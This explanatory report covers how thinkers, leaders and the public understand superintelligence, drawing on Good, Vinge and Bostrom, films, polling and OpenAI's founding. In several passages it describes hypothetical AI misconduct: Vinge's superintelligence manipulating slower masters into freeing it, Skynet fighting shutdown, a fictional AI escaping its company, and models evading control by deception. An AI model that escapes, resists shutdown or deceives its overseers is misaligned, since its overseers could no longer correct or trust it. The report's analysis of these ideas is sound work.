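# What leaders and the public mean by "superintelligence", and how it shapes government and corporate decisions

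## What the word has meant since 1965

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Mathematicians and philosophers have written about it since the 1960s, usually as a possible future machine. Over the past decade the idea has reached company founders, prime ministers, legislators and the US president, who in September 2026 ordered his government to call artificial intelligence (AI) "Super Intelligence". *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026), an explainer for the defence news site Defense One, describes the order as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

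All of these people reason with a working idea of what superintelligence is, when it will come and who will control it. This report calls that idea a conception. Two people can share a definition and still hold very different conceptions, because the definitions leave a lot out.

### From Good to Bostrom

The idea is older than the word "superintelligence". The British statistician Irving John Good described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine that would "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent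 machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) repeats the "last invention" line without that condition.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage, including its proviso. He thought Good had stopped short of the disturbing part, which was that such a machine would no more be our tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge called its arrival the Singularity, a point past which existing ideas about the world stop working. He described four ways it might happen. A computer might wake up, or a large network and its users might wake up together. People might merge so closely with their computers that the pair counts as superhuman,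 or biologists might improve the human brain.

Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He doubted that speed alone would produce the strong kind, since a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand subjective years might still not produce a single human insight.

Most later writers rely on the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. He left open what it runs on and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and are worse than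 one person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, tentatively defines a superintelligence more loosely, as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters (reprinted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025). The book describes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, which is roughly Vinge's weak kind. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on jobs that split into parts. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, describes the third form as at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Bostrom thought that any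 of the three could eventually build the other two.

The collective form fits a little awkwardly with the 1998 exclusion of companies. Bostrom's answer is that the group must vastly outperform any existing thinking system across many general fields, which today's corporations don't do.

All three men also predicted when it would happen. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Bostrom argued in 1998 for a date in the first third of this century. Vinge's and Bostrom's forecasts could still prove correct.

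### AI, AGI and superintelligence

AI in general means any computer system that does tasks that normally take human intelligence. Stockfish, for example, plays chess better than any person alive but can do nothing else.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. There is no agreed example, but a system that could learn bookkeeping and then contract law within a year, and do both as well as a trained person, would be a reasonable candidate. A superintelligence would far outperform the best accountants, lawyers, physicists and diplomats at their own jobs.

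In practice, AGI means different things to different companies, and some of the differences involve money. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But press reports from December 2024, cited in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe an agreement with Microsoft under which OpenAI reaches AGI only when its systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the same system can count as AGI under one definition and fail under another, so better test results will not end the disagreement.

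Google DeepMind researchers tried to clarify the terms with a scale called "Levels of AGI". According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The DeepMind researchers placed the systems of about 2024 at the first level, "Emerging", which is below "Competent". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports scores from a different test framework, which covers ten cognitive domains. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The models did well at mathematics and general knowledge but badly at storing long-term memories. Both models are now old, but researchers still call this kind of uneven profile "jagged".

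Definitions of superintelligence also differ. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) shows that, on the DeepMind scale, artificial superintelligence (ASI) begins when a general system outperforms 100% of humans, by any margin. Bostrom requires a large margin. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested a system as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), instead require a system to be more capable than large organisations of people. A machine slightly better than the best human at everything would therefore count as superintelligent on the DeepMind scale but fall far short of Chalmers's standard.

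### Three inferences that came with the word

None of the definitions implies that superintelligence will arrive suddenly, turn hostile or rule the world. Each of those claims needs its own argument.

Good inferred that AI able to improve AI would set off rapid, self-reinforcing progress, known as an intelligence explosion. The inference fails if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if chips, energy or experiments limit progress. Genewein and colleagues expect such frictions to slow progress eventually, but say nobody knows at what point.

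Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. It concerns which minds are possible, not how likely anyone is to build a dangerous one. He also argued that agents with very different final goals would still share some intermediate ones, such as staying in existence.

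Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted this for very fast changes in capability, especially if they took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. American advocates of a race with China have since applied the idea to states instead of machines.

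### Five points on which conceptions differ

Anyone who wants to announce the arrival of superintelligence, or ban it, needs a threshold for what counts. Genewein and colleagues instead treat it as a matter of degree, placing AGI and superintelligence on one continuum with a theoretical endpoint they call Universal AI. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) goes further and treats intelligence as "a space, not a gate", a collection of abilities that vary separately. On that view, it is more useful to ask which abilities a system has and how reliable they are than whether it is superintelligent yet.

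Good, Vinge and Bostrom all wrote about superintelligence as something in the future, but some technology leaders now use the word about the present. On 21 November 2026 Elon Musk credited a mathematical result to "super intelligence", as something that already exists, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence की दस्तक* (2026) reproduces. A day later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", which places it between present and future. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, covering Wang's post, calls superintelligence hypothetical and notes that no agreed technical threshold for it exists. The headline of Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* objects more bluntly that using the name doesn't make it accurate. Companies may have a commercial motive for keeping the timing vague. *Pathways to AGI* (2026)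 argues that if superintelligence always lies just out of reach, a company can sell each small improvement as a step towards it and leave questions of liability for later.

People also disagree on whether superintelligence means a tool or an agent. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, promotes a "Humanist Superintelligence" that stays "in service of people", which makes it a tool. Vinge denied that a superintelligence could be a tool. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) has a separate category for tool AI, which people keep under guaranteed control, and compares dealing with superintelligence to negotiating with a more advanced civilisation.

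Whether people could control a superintelligence is a separate question from whether it is an agent or a tool, since an agent might be obedient and a tool might be dangerous in the wrong hands. Vinge argued against control with a thought experiment in which you are locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over years of your own time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He was responding to the engineer Eric Drexler, who held that people could confine such a machine and use its results safely. People still make Vinge's argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions on AI risk into chains of reasoning, found four speakers arguing that the gap in intelligence alone makes AI uncontrollable, and twelve arguing that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would wipe out humanity. Unlike the first argument,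 the second leaves open the possibility that a superintelligence with the right goals would be safe. Bostrom allowed that if designers could give a system a stable goal of their choosing, they could predict that it would pursue that goal, and greater intelligence would make it better at doing so. Vinge's prisoner wants to leave, so his argument depends largely on whether a machine would want to as well.

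The last point is whether superintelligence would have one owner or many. Anyone who expects it to give a decisive strategic advantage expects one. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* relays Bostrom's argument that an AI might press such an advantage where a government would hesitate, because humans are wary of staking everything on an even bet and a machine need not be. Falling computing costs favour many owners, at least for abilities that already exist. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and around $15,000 in eight, which is within reach of a small business. They also note that people may still need the newest and largest models in contests such as cyber-defence. One owner could therefore still control the most advanced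 AI even if everyone had access to cheap AI.

### AI in late 2026

AI systems now do some things that very few people could do, and a few that nobody had done. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. They also list the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel, with draft patches. On 21 November a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that mathematicians are still scrutinising the proof. Outlook India describes a smaller result, in which an unreleased Claude model improved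 a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2% but left the hypothesis unsolved, so the larger claim is not yet safe to rely on. Outlook India also cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 for the finding that AI systems still make basic errors in multi-step projects and generate false information. That report dates from early in the year and may understate what the newest models can do, but Wang, who is no sceptic, also names gaps in specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. AI agents do a growing share of Anthropic's development work, though no AI has yet built its successor on its own. The feats described here all come from mathematics and software, where a computer can check much of the work, whereas Bostrom's definition covers practically every field. On this evidence, a superintelligence in his sense does not exist. Whether one is near is a matter of forecasting, and *'I was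 seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts say it may come as soon as 2027.

### Four questions for each case

Leaders who talk about superintelligence and then sign something are sometimes acting on that idea, but they may have other reasons. A president can pick up the word after making up his mind, and a founder can believe in a danger and also want investors. Four questions help to show whether the idea influenced the decision. What was the conception, on the five points above? Where did it come from, for example a book, a film, an adviser or a company with something to sell? What did the person or body decide, as opposed to announce? What else, such as profit, votes or fear of a rival, could explain the decision if nobody involved had heard of superintelligence?

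## Films, books and polls: how the public pictures superintelligence

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press in the autumn of 2026 that his main worry about AI was losing his job to driverless trucks. He also brought up "Terminator", a film "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Far more people have seen that film than have read Good or Bostrom, and at least two American presidents have seen films about dangerous machines.

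### What films add to the theory

Film-makers and theorists have long borrowed from each other. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew, and Vinge wrote science fiction novels. In *Terminator 2* (1991) a military AI, Skynet, learns at a "geometric rate", becomes self-aware at 2.14 one August morning, and starts a nuclear war when its operators panic and try to switch it off. This is a fairly accurate depiction of an intelligence explosion, followed by a machine trying to stay in existence, which is one of Bostrom's intermediate goals.

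The film also includes several things that the theory doesn't require. Skynet becomes conscious at a particular minute and uses humanoid robots to fight. A superintelligence might act entirely through email and a bank account. Films also need a hero who has some chance of winning. A machine that could out-plan everyone would win quickly, so screenwriters usually give it a weakness that someone can find near the end.

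*Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter* (2018) grew out of workshops that the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. It concluded that popular English-language stories about AI tend towards extremes of hope or fear and usually give the machine a human-like body. The academy worried that such stories would create false expectations and pull public debate and regulation towards robot uprisings and away from problems that existing software already causes. The worry is reasonable, but the workshops collected expert opinion and did not measure whether stories have that effect.

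Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who both worked on the project, later examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) and found four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope that machines will let them live much longer, but fear losing their humanity. They hope for a life without work, but fear becoming useless. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that people will then stop needing one another. They hope that AI will give them power over their enemies, but fear that it will turn on them. Cave and Dihal thought that the balance between each hope and its fear depends largely on whether people believe they will stay in control. The last pair matches two conceptions of superintelligence that recur among political leaders, as a weapon for defeating enemies and as something that escapes human control.

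Cave, Kate Coughlan and Dihal then surveyed 1,078 people in Britain for *Scary Robots* (2019), showing them a short description of each hope and each fear. Only one of the eight, AI making everyday life easier, produced more excitement than concern. When asked what AI is, 42% gave a plausible definition and 25% said it meant robots. Many also felt they had no influence over where AI was going, because companies and governments would decide or because technology simply advances. Theusch said much the same seven years later: "It's going to evolve." The survey is consistent with films shaping opinion but can't show that they do, since a person who dislikes computers may also enjoy films in which computers are the villains.

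### Books, companies and newspapers

Two bestselling books did a good deal to bring the theory to general readers. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is dense and careful, but it opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to find an owl chick and raise it as a helper, and who put off working out how to tame an owl until they have one. The book's best-known example is also a story, about an AI that is given the job of making paperclips and turns everything within reach into them. Elon Musk recommended the book in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

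Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a much wider audience. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems by training, without designing what goes on inside, so a system's goals will differ from those its developers wanted. A superintelligence with such goals, they say, would use the world's matter and energy in ways that leave no room for people. They want governments to stop its development everywhere. They too include a story, in which an AI escapes its company and gradually takes over. The biggest difference from *Terminator* is that their machine doesn't hate anyone, which someone who remembers only the book's title could easily miss.

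Companies are the other big source. Since 2023, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft have all announced teams or research programmes devoted to superintelligence. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), a study of British AI coverage by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, found that nearly 60% of articles centred on an industry product, initiative or announcement. About 12% mentioned Musk. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), by Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund, analysed 5,846 English-language news articles from the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The volume of coverage rose tenfold after the release. Journalists quoted or discussed experts and political leaders more, associated AI more closely with danger, and ascribed different human-like qualities to it. By the middle of 2023, readers could find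 professors and chief executives on the front page describing AI in terms similar to those used in films.

### Two presidents at Camp David

Fred Kaplan's history of cyber-conflict, *Dark Territory* (2016), gives the best-known account of a film influencing a president. On 4 June 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David. In the film, a teenager dials into a military computer, mistakes its nuclear war simulation for a game, and nearly starts a real war. A few days later, in a White House meeting about arms control, Reagan described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anyone could really break into the military's computers like that. About a week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think".

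In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, on the security of government telecommunications and computer systems. It gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which until then had mostly intercepted other countries' communications, a leading role in protecting American ones. Members of Congress disliked the idea of an intelligence agency overseeing civilian computers, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 gave that job to a civilian standards body.

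The story is probably partly true. Reagan asked a specific question, and he could order people to answer it. The screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had been warning about insecure military networks since 1967, so the film exposed a president who was unlikely to read a technical paper to an expert's concern. But by 1983 some officials already wanted stronger protection. The same summer, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee broke into a computer at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, which gave Washington another reason to act. The directive came fifteen months after the film, and nobody can say how much later it would have come without *WarGames*, or whether it would have come at all.

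Reagan's question and the directive also dealt with only one of the two frightening ideas in *WarGames*, that a stranger can get into the computer. The other is that the computer, once started, keeps pursuing a war that its owners don't want. That idea is closer to what Good and Vinge wrote about, but nothing in the directive addresses it.

Joe Biden's case is more recent and much weaker. In 2023 he watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, at Camp David with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. "If he hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI," Reed told the Associated Press, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

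Reed assumed that Biden was already concerned about AI before he saw the film, and the dates support him. The White House had called in the heads of the leading AI companies in May, two months before the film reached cinemas, and seven companies had agreed to voluntary safety commitments in July. Reed also said that Biden had been alarmed by fake pictures of himself and his dog, and by software that can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. The order covered fraud, discrimination, workers' rights, and labels for AI-generated content. It also required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety-test results, and its definition of a risky model included one that could evade human control by deception. The Entity does this in the film, but so do the systems in many papers that Biden's advisers could have read, and no published record connects the clause to the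 film. The film may have made the president more receptive to work that his staff were already doing.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics of the film version often argue that worrying about Skynet distracts the public from present harms such as biased hiring software and faked videos. *Nature* made the case in a 2023 editorial, *Stop Talking About Tomorrow's AI Doomsday When AI Poses Risks Today*.

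Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the idea in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance so they couldn't pick a favourable comparison later. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about the harm it does now or about its benefits. Everyone then rated how worried they were about various risks.

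Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not change their concern about immediate harms, which should have fallen if the critics were right. Participants in general were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that one worry pushes out another in a reader's mind. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, because a front page has room for only one lead story and a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings. Participants also answered right after reading a few headlines, whereas people absorb films and news over years. A critic could accept every result in the paper and still argue that ministers spent 2023 on the wrong problem. Testing that would require comparing what legislators worked on before and after they started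 talking about extinction.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". The preamble describes superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition. It also praises AI tools for the benefits they could bring to health and prosperity, so the statement does not oppose AI in general.

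More than 800 people had signed by publication, and many thousands signed later. The early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. They also included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. The chief executives of the companies trying to build superintelligence did not sign at launch.

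The wording probably made such a coalition possible. In its open letter of March 2023, the same institute had asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, so readers could argue about the date and the threshold. The 2025 statement sets no date and doesn't specify who would impose the prohibition, how anyone would recognise a forbidden project, or how many scientists make a consensus. A signatory could have in mind a treaty, a national law or a moral norm. Senator Bernie Sanders has since proposed an actual ban, and a bill has to settle such questions.

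The second condition is about public opinion, and the institute published a poll alongside the statement. It surveyed about 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, and 73% supported strong regulation of advanced AI. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development, which the institute described as the status quo.

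The 64% combines people who oppose superintelligence outright with people who would accept it on conditions. "Until it is proven safe" also makes the cautious answer attractive, because few people would choose to have something powerful before it is shown to be safe. A company executive could object to "unregulated" too, since fraud and product liability laws already apply to AI companies. These problems don't mean that the true figure is low. The AI Policy Institute, another American organisation that campaigns for stronger rules, asked a differently worded question. According to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*, 75% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans in its polling thought that US policy should prevent AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities. But both sponsors already wanted stricter rules, so polls by universities and news organisations are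 a useful check.

### What the pollsters of 2026 asked

Few of the independent polls mention superintelligence. Pollsters usually ask about "AI" and let respondents decide what that means. Quinnipiac University (2026) supplied a definition in a March 2026 poll, describing AI as "technology that enables computers to complete tasks that humans typically do", such as creating text and images and making decisions. After hearing it, 45% of adults said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, and 53% said just some or hardly anything. A year earlier the figures were 47% and 51%, so twelve months of heavy news coverage had not made people feel better informed. Feeling informed isn't a reliable measure of knowledge, however. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), based on a survey of 5,154 adults, the researcher Katherine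 Ognyanova says that using AI appears to raise people's confidence "considerably faster than it increases knowledge".

Quinnipiac's definition describes a chatbot, which is far from Bostrom's superintelligence or Skynet. Yet when Quinnipiac asked adults in September about "future AI systems", 73% were very or somewhat concerned that such systems could potentially threaten human survival, as Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* gives the sample as 1,202 people. In an April 2025 poll, described in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* by two political scientists who ran it, 56% of Americans worried that AI will threaten the future of humanity. Fear may well have grown between the two polls, but we can't tell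 by how much from these two results. "Could potentially" is easier to agree with than "will", and Quinnipiac's 73% includes people who were only "somewhat concerned"; 38% were very concerned.

In the same Quinnipiac poll, 52% of people said they were more afraid of humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more afraid of AI agents doing it on their own. This is evidence against the view that the public simply absorbed its fears from films, in which the machine usually turns on people. It is also consistent with the Zurich experiments, in which people worried more about nearer dangers.

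Most Americans say AI is moving too fast, and the wording of the question changes that result little. The poll behind Theusch's interview, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found 64% of Americans saying AI is developing too fast, 27% saying "about right" and 8% "too slow". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share who say AI is moving too fast at 63%, from a February survey of 5,119 adults. Fox News asked in January about the use of AI instead of its development, and six in ten voters said it was moving too quickly. *The Economist* and YouGov got 71% in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

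The other answers vary more between the two polls. In Pew's poll, 21% said the pace was about right or too slow, and 16% chose "not sure". AP-NORC's results have no "not sure" category, and 35% said the pace was about right or too slow. Some of that 35% may therefore have had no opinion.

Quinnipiac's September poll asked what US companies should do about AI, and El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the full results. Slowing down so that safety can be evaluated got 47%, stopping the development of powerful systems until then got 30%, continuing at the present pace got 14%, and going faster got 5%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports in its headline that Americans want to slow development "but not stop it". The Future of Life Institute's 64% came from a question about superhuman AI, while Quinnipiac asked about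 "powerful" AI, so the results don't contradict each other. But when people could choose to slow down, fewer than a third chose the option that most resembles the 2025 statement. Citing the statement's poll as support for halting today's AI projects overstates its findings.

Questions that make people choose between two good things produce the most lopsided results. Fox News asked registered voters in December 2025 whether they preferred careful development to manage risks or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. El Balad reports that a similar share, 81%, put safety before staying ahead in innovation in Quinnipiac's poll, yet 69% of the same people said it was important for the US to keep competing with China. Many Americans evidently want both, though how many depends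 partly on the answer scale. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half said competing with China was "extremely" or "very" important, and a pollster who also counts "somewhat" will get a bigger number.

A poll is a tougher test of support for regulation if people hear the case against it before they answer. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland did this with 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five of the survey's proposals for domestic AI regulation. Support for some regulation therefore seems fairly solid, though the exact percentages are uncertain.

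### The 71% and the 25%

Two figures from a separate Quinnipiac poll were the most widely repeated that autumn. The poll surveyed 1,032 registered voters from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.8 points, according to JNS's *Trump approval ties lowest level in Quinnipiac polling*. Quinnipiac University reported in the headline of *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) that 71% "prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails". Tim Malloy, the university's polling analyst, described the choice more loosely in WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), as one between someone who is "into the guardrails and slow it down a bit" and someone who is "more go, go, go". WSHU, a public radio station, itself wrote that voters are "more likely" to vote for a candidate who supports stricter guardrails, and the Taiwanese site NOWnews used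 similar wording.

These are three different questions. Malloy's version adds slowing down, which the headline doesn't mention, and gives the opponent a rather silly position. The "more likely" version has no opponent, so a loyal Republican could agree with it and still never vote for a Democrat. The headline's version makes the smallest claim and is the safest to repeat. In all three versions, the 71% reflects only a preference about candidates' positions on AI.

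The other figure is Trump's approval rating on AI, which was 25%, with 58% disapproving. As NOWnews points out, the 25% was lower than his ratings on the economy, Iran and China in the same poll, but 17% of voters expressed no view on his handling of AI, compared with 4% on the economy. By disapproval, AI was one of his better issues: 65% disapproved of him on the economy and 66% on Iran. The AP-NORC poll, which covered all adults, found 67% disapproving of his handling of AI, nine points more than Quinnipiac found on what sounds like the same question. Trump thought AI had a branding problem, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports, and he renamed it on the day Quinnipiac published its figures.

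### How much voters care

In all of these polls, the pollsters raised the subject of AI. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a May poll in which 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. A month later, pollsters for the news company Puck asked voters to pick the biggest issue facing the country from a list, and 1% chose artificial intelligence, according to the *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). In the *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), it was 2%, or 4% counting second choices, against 45% for the cost of living.

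Both results can be right. Respondents can easily call something urgent when the pollster has asked about nothing else, while Puck's question makes them weigh AI against rent and groceries. Puck's list may also undercount concern about AI, since a trucker who expects software to take his job could reasonably tick "jobs and the economy". Both Puck surveys came before the September warnings and arguments about rogue AI agents, so the figure may have risen since.

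A politician who compared the Fox and Puck polls in the summer of 2026 could have concluded that voters would approve of AI regulation but that few would punish politicians who failed to pass it. Voters also disagreed about who should do the regulating. In the Fox poll of December 2025, 28% preferred the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About four in ten people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI. This leaves leaders a lot of freedom to follow their own idea of superintelligence, or their advisers'.

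The exception may be data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI companies need. Nearly three-quarters of voters in Quinnipiac's September poll opposed having one in their community, including 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans. Malloy attributed this to concerns about the environment, noise and energy use. Leaders in New York and Connecticut have already approved moratoriums on data centres or spoken out against them, according to WSHU, and the reasons they give are unrelated to superintelligence.

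## OpenAI and Anthropic: the argument for building what one fears

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in a blog post titled *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. That December he and Elon Musk announced OpenAI, a laboratory that set out to build general AI.

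The founders had an argument for building what they feared, and Anthropic and several other companies exist because of some version of it. Critics of AI companies often attribute the decision to hypocrisy or marketing instead.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. Superintelligence is possible and could be catastrophic.
2. Someone will build it, whatever we do.
3. A careful builder is more likely to get a good outcome than a careless one.
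4. So careful people should build it, and should try to get there first.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that someone will build superintelligence anyway. In an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that the world would own through some kind of non-profit, with researchers paid as they would be at a start-up.

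Even if nobody can stop AI for ever, governments might delay it by ten or twenty years, which would be valuable if safety research needs the time. Altman knew about the option of delay. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, published a few days after the first post, he called for regulation and guessed that superhuman machines were probably still decades away. He wanted rules that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because he thought a lot would depend on the first such machine.

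Building superintelligence first matters as much as this argument assumes only if the winner gains something like Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. If five laboratories build it within a few months of each other, the most careful one may have little influence over what happens next.

The argument also assumes that the careful builder doesn't change the race by joining it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google working alone has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful rival would have a 10% chance. If the rival joins and is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk falls to 15%. But if the competition makes both hurry, and that adds ten percentage points to each figure, the overall risk is 25%, which is higher than if the rival had stayed out.

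### What the founders told each other

Musk had invested in DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, before Google bought it in January 2014. That June, he told CNBC he had invested to keep an eye on AI rather than to make money, and he mentioned *Terminator*. By October he was calling AI probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He then gave $10 million for research into the danger. Both he and Altman feared AI before either had an AI company to promote.

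The emails that OpenAI and Musk later released in their legal fight are better evidence than the blog posts, because the founders didn't write them for customers. But each side published emails chosen to embarrass the other.

The private messages match the public statements about the danger. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk as saying in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

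OpenAI's public statements about openness didn't match what its founders said privately. At its launch OpenAI said it would encourage its researchers to publish, and Altman told an interviewer that many AIs in many hands would stop the occasional bad actor, much as most people keep criminals in check. In *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay reposted by the Future of Life Institute, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that Altman was talking about who would "use" a superintelligence as if it were a microwave. Someone sent the essay to Musk, who forwarded it to his co-founders. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, answered that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI, not that OpenAI had to share the science. Musk replied "Yup".

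The worst arguments were about control. In September 2017 Musk registered a company as a possible new home for OpenAI's work, and according to OpenAI he walked away when he did not get majority equity and full control. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that because he was worried about Demis Hassabis of DeepMind creating an "AGI dictatorship", it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk himself could become the dictator. Musk called their message "the final straw". A few months later he proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which he described in an email quoted by Fortune (2024) as the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google".

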